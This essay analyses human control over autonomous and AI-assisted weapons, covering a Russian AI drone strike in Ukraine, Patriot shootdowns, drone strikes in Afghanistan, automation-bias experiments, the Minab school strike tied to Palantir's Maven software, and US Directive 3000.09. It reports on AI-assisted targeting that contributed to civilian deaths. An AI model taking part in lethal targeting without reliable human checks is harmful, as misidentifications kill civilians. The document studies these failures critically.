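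The drones in the attack carried cameras, but investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator. The drones were flying in a group of about six, and none was transmitting. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell these computers in Russia, but resellers do, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). The computer that experts examined was not encrypted, so they could read its code and its stored images of the terrain. They said the code showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

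This is much stronger evidence than a missing antenna alone, though all of it comes from the Ukrainian side. Officials showed reporters two other drones from the attack, and the newspaper photographed the computers inside. Its article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

A person chose the petrol station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed the drone towards a specific location, where the software was supposed to pick out something such as a propane tank. That is a narrower choice than "fully autonomous" suggests. The published accounts do not establish whether the drone could attack only that station or would have attacked a similar tank anywhere along the route. In the first case, the software was doing little more than selecting an aiming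 point; in the second, it was selecting its own targets.

The drone hit a wall before reaching its target and exploded, scattering fragments across the area, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a flying error. Human pilots make these too, and Jajcay writes that even experienced ones routinely crash into trees and power lines. But the people who launched this drone had aimed it at a petrol station in a city. A pilot with a working camera might have seen people sheltering there and turned away, and the people who launched the drone had given up that chance before take-off.

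Ukraine said Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July that Ukraine was testing its own in Crimea. By late August, no deaths from the Crimea tests had been reported.

### Does jamming make human control impractical?

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that human control becomes an illusion when drones fly behind enemy lines under jamming, because the pilot has no input and nobody can check afterwards what the drone detected. He concludes that states need a treaty and that companies should be liable for what their weapons do. Others, including ministers who cite this war as a reason to change policy, can conclude from the same jamming that the rules should allow more autonomy.

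Near the front, fibre-optic drones let a pilot keep control of an attack despite jamming, at ranges of 15 to 25 kilometres and sometimes much further. They cost more and are less manoeuvrable than radio-controlled drones, so an army that uses only fibre-optic drones will have to forgo some attacks, particularly in woodland. But both armies use them in large numbers because they work. Radio control also still works some of the time. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in just under a third of the sorties Jajcay tallied, although he found FPV flights effectively impossible whenever jammers were switched on nearby.

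Keeping a drone connected to its pilot is harder at long range, but armies still use pilots for distant attacks. Euromaidan Press' *Two targets and ammo with one drone* describes a Ukrainian crew, including a pilot and a navigator, that attacks trucks and cars 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front. Some drones use mobile phone networks to stay in contact with their operators. If the target is a refinery hundreds of kilometres away, a person can choose it before launch because it does not move. Software that chooses targets itself is therefore most useful against moving targets that are beyond the reach of a cable and in places where jamming blocks every other link.

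Recognition errors would do the most harm on roads far from the front, which carry more civilian traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognises 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for them. On a road with equal numbers of each, about one in fifty of the vehicles it selects would be civilian. If civilian vehicles outnumber military trucks by fifty to one, slightly more than half would be. The same effect occurs with any recognition system, including a human one. A pilot who is unsure can look again or ask the navigator what the observer drone shows. Software can also be programmed to hold fire when uncertain, but it will then miss more real targets, and its makers need to know how often it is wrong when it reports high confidence.

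Neither army has published error rates from combat. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. In August 2026, Meduza reported that large-scale use of machine vision was still limited to the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that, according to Small Wars Journal, still needs a person for the last step.

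## What accidents, inquiries and experiments show about the operator's control

A person who must approve each shot controls the attack only if they can tell when a shot would be wrong and have the time and authority to refuse it. Jamming, delays and cameras with a narrow field of view make this harder. But in most of the best-documented failures, someone still had the means to stop the attack. Some crews trusted a computer too much, and others believed mistaken reports from people.

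### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence missile system whose crew watch radar tracks from a control cabin. In its semi-automatic mode a person must approve each engagement (a human "in the loop"), while in its automatic mode the system engages targets unless a person intervenes (a human "on the loop"). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on its author's more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as a US Army psychologist.

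The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a defender would accept almost any risk. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Early studies that Hawley worked on found that its software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous tracks, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army came out of the war confident in the system, then cut crew training and assigned less experienced soldiers to the crews.

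On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both men aboard. The system had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the jet did not answer the battery's electronic identification request. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to recognise generic threats but not false alarms, and they launched in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

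Commanders then wanted a second look at any target before launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

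Both attacks went wrong at the fix step, when the computer misidentified what the radar had detected. In the second, nobody decided to attack. The officer's order released the missile, but he either did not know or did not remember which mode the batteries were in. A log matching each shot to a human command would have made this attack look controlled.

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school described a crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. After long periods in which the system is right, they stop checking, and when something unusual happens they need time to work out what is happening. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence an engagement once it had begun. The Army had also trained crews in fixed drills and taught them to trust the system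 without question. Hawley concludes that a supervised weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. US rules had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience officials thought it was enough to have someone at the console, whatever their skill.

Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper, so he has some interest in being proved right. The Army's board of inquiry also criticised the rote training, but it recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley thought unfair. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the shootings back to how the military buys and develops software. It also examines the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, and later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation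 software. Both explanations can be true of Patriot, since designers built the all-or-nothing mode and the Army sent poorly prepared crews to supervise it.

After the second shooting, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This gave control back to people but made the system nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before a crew can get permission.

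### One operator, several weapons

Mary Cummings, an engineering researcher and former US Navy fighter pilot, examined the same tendency in a 2004 paper on automation bias. The paper discusses tests in which operators used a simulated control screen to redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. They had to choose which missile to send to an urgent new target, and a computer could recommend one. Operators tended to accept a wrong recommendation without looking for information that contradicted it. A simulation cannot reproduce the pressure of a real attack, but the test was favourable to operators in one respect, because they had only one decision to make.

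An operator who controls several weapons has less attention for each decision. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can run, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to one vehicle before it can continue alone. Neglect time is how long it can then continue before it needs attention again. If a drone needs 30 seconds of attention and then flies by itself for 90 seconds, the operator can use those 90 seconds to attend to three others. One person can therefore run four drones, or (30 + 90) / 30.

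| Interaction time | Neglect time | Drones per operator | Share of the operator's time for each drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | none | 1 | 100% |
| 30 seconds | 90 seconds | 4 | 25% |
| 30 seconds | 570 seconds | 20 | 5% |
| 300 seconds | 90 seconds | 1.3 | 77% |

Suppose an operator is searching for trucks with four drones, and a truck comes into one drone's view at a random moment. Three times out of four, the operator is busy with another drone and takes an average of 45 seconds to return to this one. By then, a truck moving at 54 kilometres an hour has travelled 675 metres. Software can keep the camera on the truck, but then the software has selected which vehicle the operator will look at.

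Four is also an upper limit, because the formula assumes that no two drones need attention at the same time. Cummings and her colleagues later added waiting time to the formula. If each drone waits 15 seconds on average, the operator can control only 90 / (30 + 15) + 1 = 3 drones.

Designers can increase the number of drones one operator can run by giving software more to do between visits, or by shortening the visits. Neither helps when a target is hard to identify. In the last row of the table, the operator needs five minutes to establish what a truck is and cannot run even a second drone. An operator with 20 drones can keep them all flying but has to rely on software to find and sort the targets, which makes the operator a supervisor even if the rules still require a human to approve each attack.

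### Uruzgan, 2010

In the best-documented mistaken drone attack, a single Predator watched the target and no software recommended it. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team was in the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, and radio intercepts suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack. Three vehicles were heading towards the team from miles away. The team's commander could not see them, so he relied on the Predator's crew in Nevada, who led him to believe that the vehicles carried only armed insurgents. He cleared two Kiowa helicopters to attack.

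The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported at least 15 dead.

Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, had been watching the same pictures and had seen children. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay based on the investigation file, they reported at least one child near one of the vehicles at 5:36 a.m., and the Predator's sensor operator objected that children would not be out at that hour. At 5:38 they reported two. The pilot passed this on to the ground team as two "possible children". The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* quotes him complaining that the screeners were "so quick to call kids but not to call a rifle".

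The crew read almost everything else as a sign of hostility. They thought cold spots on the men's chests in the infrared picture were hidden weapons. When two people seemed to scuffle in the back of a truck, the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without asking the screeners. When the travellers stopped to pray at dawn, the sensor operator said this was what the Taliban did. When an adolescent was later reported, the reply was that "teenagers can fight".

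Other people could have caught the mistake. A special forces operations centre at Kandahar was showing the Predator's video on a large screen, but the captain on night duty had been in the post for three weeks and saw no reason to wake the three senior officers. Nobody called the military lawyers at two special forces centres. The commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the helicopter crews were told that it was an emergency and that troops were already fighting.

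Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, concluded that the crew's reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional" and that they had "ignored or downplayed" evidence that the convoy was harmless (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010). He also blamed the command posts for failing to analyse what the drone had found. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO force, reprimanded four senior officers and admonished two junior ones. The US Air Force (2010) described problems with communication, experience and decision-making in both ground and air units.

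The find and track steps worked, since the Americans followed the convoy for more than four hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011). The fix step failed because nobody established who was in the vehicles. The checks in the target step should have exposed this failure but barely took place. During the engagement, the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing and realised that women and children might be present, but they had already hit the vehicles.

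The Predator's crew influenced the attack by describing the scene, not by firing, so a rule that a person must pull the trigger would have changed nothing. More time would probably not have helped either. McHale praised the ground commander for waiting several hours, but the crew spent those hours collecting support for what they already believed.

Holder (2022) argues in *Compliance Trap* that the transcripts show something worse than error, because the people involved wanted a strike and worked to make it justifiable under the rules. Some remarks support him, such as a crew member's hope that the passengers would get out of the river and "show us all their weapons". But the crew also seem to have believed that the convoy was about to attack American soldiers, and the two motives are hard to separate in a transcript. On either reading, the operators treated the requirement for positive identification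 as an obstacle.

### Stress and fatigue among drone crews

The Uruzgan crew worked through the Afghan night, as drone crews often do. In a survey published in 2008 by Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School, nearly 40 per cent of Predator crew members reported a moderate to high likelihood of falling asleep at the controls. A US Air Force survey in 2010 and 2011 found high stress among nearly half of its Predator and Reaper pilots. They mainly blamed long hours, changing shifts and too few staff, and said less about the violence they saw.

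Findings on lasting psychological harm are less dramatic. In 2014 the Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported that 4.3 per cent of 1,084 drone operators had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. A 2013 military study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjustment for differences such as age and previous deployments, the two groups did not differ significantly in their rates of mental health diagnoses.

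Both methods could miss cases because a pilot who admits to a psychological problem may lose permission to fly. None of these studies measured whether tired or distressed crews misidentify more targets. Fatigue is still a plausible danger because crews spend much of their time watching a screen on which nothing happens, the same task the Patriot crews failed at.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a similar car. The missile killed ten civilians, including seven children and the car's driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation.

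The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, presented the official findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief. The Americans had followed the car for about eight hours and interpreted its stops, and the containers of water that men loaded into it, as evidence of the suspected plot.

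As in Uruzgan, the tracking worked but the fix step failed. The assess step also failed when officials took signs of a second explosion as evidence that the car had contained a bomb. The military defended the strike for more than two weeks, until reporters and its own review showed otherwise.

The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. In Said's view, this was easy to miss in real time, but outsiders cannot judge because the full report is classified. Two minutes is far longer than the delay on a satellite link, however, and the crew could have held fire or, after launch, steered the missile away. Said recommended better sharing of information during a strike and a separate team to question the identification. Such a team would have been useful in Uruzgan, where the screeners did raise doubts but the crew decided how to pass them on.

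### Experiments with computer advice, 2022 to 2025

Armies now also use software that recommends targets, and researchers have tested how readily people accept such advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

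People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People seem to rely on AI more when they know a little about it, and to become more careful as they learn more. But these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The task was also so hard that participants had good reason to take advice. In five practice rounds, they got an average of 2.65 right, when guessing would have produced 2.5.

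*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much stronger effects. Participants saw eight images in succession, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. Its responses were random, but participants did not know this. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

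The first experiment had 135 participants and the second, online, had 423. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 66.7 per cent in the second. Their initial identifications were right 72.1 and 65.0 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 and 41.3 per cent in the rounds where the robot disagreed. Because the initial identifications were right more often than wrong and the robot disagreed at random, most reversals replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

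These participants could not look at the evidence again, so they had to choose between a weak memory and a robot that seemed intelligent. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers. A drone crew watching a truck on screen, by contrast, can zoom in or ask for a second aircraft. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task does not resemble military procedure and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. Their results are most relevant to an operator who must decide quickly and cannot check the advice another way. The results also suggest that the common safeguard of making operators commit to an answer before they see the machine's advice has limits, because most of these participants still gave way.

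In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

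The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They changed their answer nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference to the matched public group. Training may explain this, but the study cannot prove it because the groups differed in other ways. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct during practice against 52 per cent for the public group. They had volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The cadets took the test at a desk, with no enemy and no superior officer waiting for an answer.

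Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Some participants may have been confident in their first answer. Still, people in this test ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, which is the reverse of the usual worry about automation bias. Another recent field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, asked participants to consider military dilemmas with advice from a robot or a human. Many questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none who received the robot's advice described following it blindly. But advice may influence people without their noticing, so their written reasons are weaker evidence than their behaviour.

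The experiments therefore give no single rate of automation bias that would apply to a weapon's crew. People seem to rely on a machine more when the task is difficult, the evidence is hard to check and the machine appears competent. Good software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

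### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an air strike hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported that at least 123 of the dead were children and that the weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which normally fly to coordinates planners have already chosen.

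The US government opened an investigation in March into the strike on a school in Iran and interviewed service members who were involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released the results by 26 November.

Public knowledge of the cause comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters about the unreleased review. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarises their account. Years earlier, the United States had listed the site as a military facility. Commercial satellite images later showed that its use had changed, with brightly coloured walls and a football pitch visible by 2018. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

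The officials also said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System. This software from the American company Palantir combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff identify targets. Some users had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a person made the final decision.

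According to press reports, Maven ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time, and the company was already in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

If the officials' account is accurate, the fix step had failed years before anyone approved the attack. Somebody had correctly identified the place as a military site, but the place changed and the database still listed it as one. Staff could have caught the error in the target step by looking at a recent image. Some apparently took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the information was current. Psychologists call this an omission error, meaning that people fail to act when a machine raises no alarm. The three tests with simulated targets measured only whether people follow wrong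 advice, so even the cadets' encouraging results are weak evidence about a case like Minab.

Palantir's reply may fairly describe what its software does, but the people who approved targets still needed to know that no person or machine was checking the age of the data. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The danger exists even without an autonomous weapon, because a person can approve every target on a list and still have little control over the attacks if the list is wrong and there is no time to check it.

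The campaign moved so quickly that people may plausibly have been short of time. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, an American unit using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that used more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Newsweek reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Each approval could have taken longer than that, since many people were working at once and planners may have prepared targets long before the war. One of the most useful facts in the unpublished report would be how long anyone spent on the school.

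### Mistakes without AI

Outdated records contributed to deaths in airstrikes before Maven existed. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. Crews aboard an aircraft can also misidentify a target. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The crew had been looking for a different building and thought the hospital matched that building's description.

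Operators sometimes make mistakes even when the system has the correct data. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people rejecting correct information from a computer under stress. *Machine Failing* includes it among accidents that flawed software development helped to cause. Aegis gave the crew the correct altitude data, but presented it in a way that made a climb easy to miss in a hurry.

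Automation can prevent mistakes as well as cause them. In the nine-country survey, AI advice helped some participants who were doing badly on their own. Among those with low practice scores, the accuracy of changes made after AI advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their knowledge and experience of AI increased. Software that compared a target list with recent satellite images might have caught the error at Minab. Whether such software would reduce mistakes overall depends on how often it and its users are wrong, separately and together. No military has published those figures from combat.

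Despite his criticism, Hawley wants Patriot to have an automatic mode. Against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, operators who approved every shot would be too slow, and some missiles would get through. He wants crews to learn from experience when they can trust the system, and to practise on difficult cases until they can recognise when it is wrong. The Army improved its training after 2003, but when Hawley wrote in 2017, crews were still making similar mistakes in tests whenever events didn't follow the script.

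## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons, 2012 to 2026

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on how much of an attack a machine may carry out. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version on 21 November 2012, nine years after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in Iraq. The Defense Department made administrative corrections in 2017 and issued a full revision on 25 January 2023. The directive binds the armed services and the defence agencies, but not the CIA. The department can rewrite it because it is a policy, not a law.

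The directive sets conditions for designing, testing and approving weapons whose software does part of the operator's work. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

### Which weapons it covers

The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, and the U.S. Department of Defense gives laser-guided and wire-guided munitions as examples. It also excludes mines, unguided munitions, unarmed drones and cyber weapons. The exclusion of hand-guided munitions leaves out some of the best-known remote-controlled weapons, including the Hellfire and TOW missiles, and a fibre-optic attack drone would presumably count as wire-guided. This exclusion makes sense in a policy about autonomy, because a person controls these weapons until they hit. Directive 3000.09 therefore did not govern the Hellfire that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, and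 the rules for most Reaper strikes come from the law of war, targeting doctrine and the rules of engagement.

The directive also does not cover systems that are not weapons. On a plain reading, this excludes the targeting software Maven, even when officers attack the targets it suggests. The 2023 version has testing rules for AI inside a weapon, but not for AI that helps staff choose what to attack. NOTUS reported that the directive has no testing rules for AI, which is true only of the second kind.

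The remaining weapons are classified by who or what selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if it can select targets to engage without an operator. A weapon can be semi-autonomous even if software finds, identifies and ranks the possible targets, provided an operator decides which individual targets or "specific target groups" to engage. The 2023 version gives one tank formation, one flight of enemy aircraft and one flotilla as examples of such a group.

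### Testing and the senior review

Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons must pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Each weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will perform by itself. Such controls might have helped the Patriot officer who ordered his launchers to "ready" in 2003 and accidentally fired a missile. The military services must also certify that operators have the right training, and they must retest the software after changes.

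The directive sets no pass mark for these tests. Its goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while allowing the mission to be carried out, and officials decide what level is acceptable for each weapon.

Autonomous weapons normally also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. In the first review, the officials check whether the design allows appropriate human judgment, limits the time and area of an attack, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The officials also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. In the second, they look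 for a completed legal review and evidence that the weapon, its controls and the operators' training work as planned.

Formal development starts only after preliminary design work, so engineers can experiment with autonomous weapons before any senior review. Fielding means any operational use, so even a prototype needs the second approval before a commander can take it into combat.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though they still have to meet the other requirements:

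- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and fire only at equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment

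Phalanx, the automatic gun that protects ships, fits the second exemption. A Patriot battery guarding a base appears to fit it as well. "Equipment" refers to what the weapon aims at, even if there are people inside, as there were in both jets that Patriots shot down in 2003.

The review applies to an existing weapon that engineers make autonomous and to a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. If the US Army gave a remote-controlled gun an automatic mode for use against people, it could not rely on the gun's earlier approval. Commanders also need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. On paper, these rules cover a gun that needs only a software change to fire by itself.

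In practice, the organisation developing a weapon has to recognise that the weapon needs the review. It must document its reasons for using an exemption and can ask a working group of officials for advice. But because the semi-autonomous category depends on a weapon's intended use, a service that wants to avoid a slow review has some reason to describe that use narrowly.

### What changed in 2023

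The 2023 revision kept the basic structure but changed several details that matter for remote-controlled weapons.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of supervised defensive weapons exempt from review | Anything except people | Equipment only |
| What those weapons may defend | Bases and vehicles with people | Uncrewed vehicles and vessels as well |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on a drone that loses its link | Must not select new targets | No separate rule |
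| "Specific target group" | Not defined | Defined, with examples |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |
| AI | No separate rules | Ethical principles and testing rules |

The removal of the rule on lost links is the most interesting change in light of the war in Ukraine. In 2012 the U.S. Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon could engage only targets that an authorised person had already chosen. Senior officials could approve exceptions through the review.

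Under the 2023 version, a drone intended to pick new targets when an enemy jams it would count as an autonomous weapon, so its developers would have to seek senior approval anyway. For a drone that picks a new target by mistake, the general testing rules apply, but there is no longer a specific design requirement. The difference may be small when a service classifies its weapons honestly, but it is larger when the maker's intentions are unclear.

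The change to the waiver is also probably less serious than it looks. The deputy secretary of defense can now waive the whole senior review, including its legal check, but the waiver does not cover the legal reviews of these weapons that a separate part of the directive requires the services to carry out. The revision also dropped "human" before "operator" in its definitions, but it defines an operator as a person.

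The wording on testing also became more modest. In 2012 tests were supposed to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but by 2023 they were supposed to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. Testing can do little more than that for software that will meet situations nobody has thought of.

### A missile, a drone and a swarm

Suppose a Reaper crew chooses a truck, the sensor operator holds a laser on it, and the pilot fires a Hellfire. The directive excludes the missile because it is a laser-guided munition under the operator's control. However, software on the aircraft may be keeping the laser on the truck, in which case "manually guided" is only loosely accurate. If the department treated the aircraft, the tracking software and the missile together as one semi-autonomous weapon, the testing rules would apply but the senior review would not, and a person would still have chosen the truck.

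Suppose a soldier flies a small attack drone towards a tank, marks the tank on the screen and lets the software steer. The enemy then jams the link, and the drone continues to the tank. The drone is still a semi-autonomous weapon after it loses the link, because the directive expressly allows terminal guidance towards a target that an operator has selected. It needs testing, clear controls and trained operators, but no senior review.

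If the software mistakes a nearby tank for the marked one, the attack is an unintended engagement, which testing should have made unlikely. If the designers programmed the drone to look for a different tank whenever it loses the marked one, the drone is an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review.

Munitions that lock on to a target only after launch can still be semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on. Suppose the target is a tank moving at 5 metres per second and the munition takes a minute to arrive. The tank can be up to 300 metres from its last known position, so the seeker may have to search a circle of about 0.28 square kilometres. If the field is otherwise empty, the crew can be fairly sure that any tank in that circle is the right one.

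In Just Security's example, the swarm arrives twenty minutes after reconnaissance spotted a tank formation, and the tanks have scattered. At an assumed 20 kilometres an hour, each tank could have travelled 6.7 kilometres, so the possible search area is about 140 square kilometres, roughly 500 times as large as in the previous example. It may also contain other tanks of the same model.

This swarm is probably not semi-autonomous, although there is an argument that it is. An operator selected a particular formation, which is one of the directive's examples of a specific target group, and its tanks are still the same tanks after they disperse. But the drones probably cannot tell which tanks belonged to the formation. If they recognise only the model, they are attacking a type of target, which is not a specific group under the directive. The rule for munitions that lock on after launch supports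 the same conclusion, because no procedure could make it likely that a search area this large contains only the chosen tanks.

The better reading is that a swarm designed to search like this is autonomous and needs senior approval twice. None of the exemptions applies, because the swarm is attacking, not defending. A designer could avoid the problem by limiting the search to a small area and a few minutes. If the tanks left that area, the drones would have to stop or contact the operator, and if the enemy had jammed the link, they could only stop. This would preserve the operator's choice but let the tanks escape, so an army may prefer the broader reading.

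### Is a person always in the loop?

The directive allows senior officials to approve weapons that select their own targets, and some defensive types do not need their approval. The defence official who told NOTUS that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" was therefore wrong about the text. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

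The official could have meant that American forces have always kept a person in the loop in practice. That is also hard to accept, because in 2003 a Patriot battery in automatic mode shot down a US Navy jet that nobody had decided to attack.

The statement would be more accurate if "in the loop" had a looser meaning. In the same reply, the official referred to keeping a person in the loop "for critical operational decisions", and said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. Someone does decide to deploy a weapon and switch it on. The Congressional Research Service similarly describes human judgment as involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. But most people who hear that a person is in the loop will assume that the person approves each target, which the directive does not require.

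### How much judgment is appropriate?

The directive does not define "appropriate", the word on which its central requirement depends. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, says the word is too vague to guarantee human control over an attack and wants the standard to be meaningful human control instead.

The US government defended the directive's vagueness in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, arguing that there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This is reasonable, because a ship's crew may have a few seconds to stop a missile, while a drone crew may watch a house for a week. A rule strict enough for the drone crew would leave the ship's crew too little time to defend it.

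However, that justifies setting different levels for different weapons, but does not justify keeping them from the public. For a class of weapon, the department could publish how long an attack may continue without a new decision, how large an area it may cover and what the operator must be able to see. Only some of these details would help an enemy. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon fails the standard, so the department is in effect the only judge of its own compliance.

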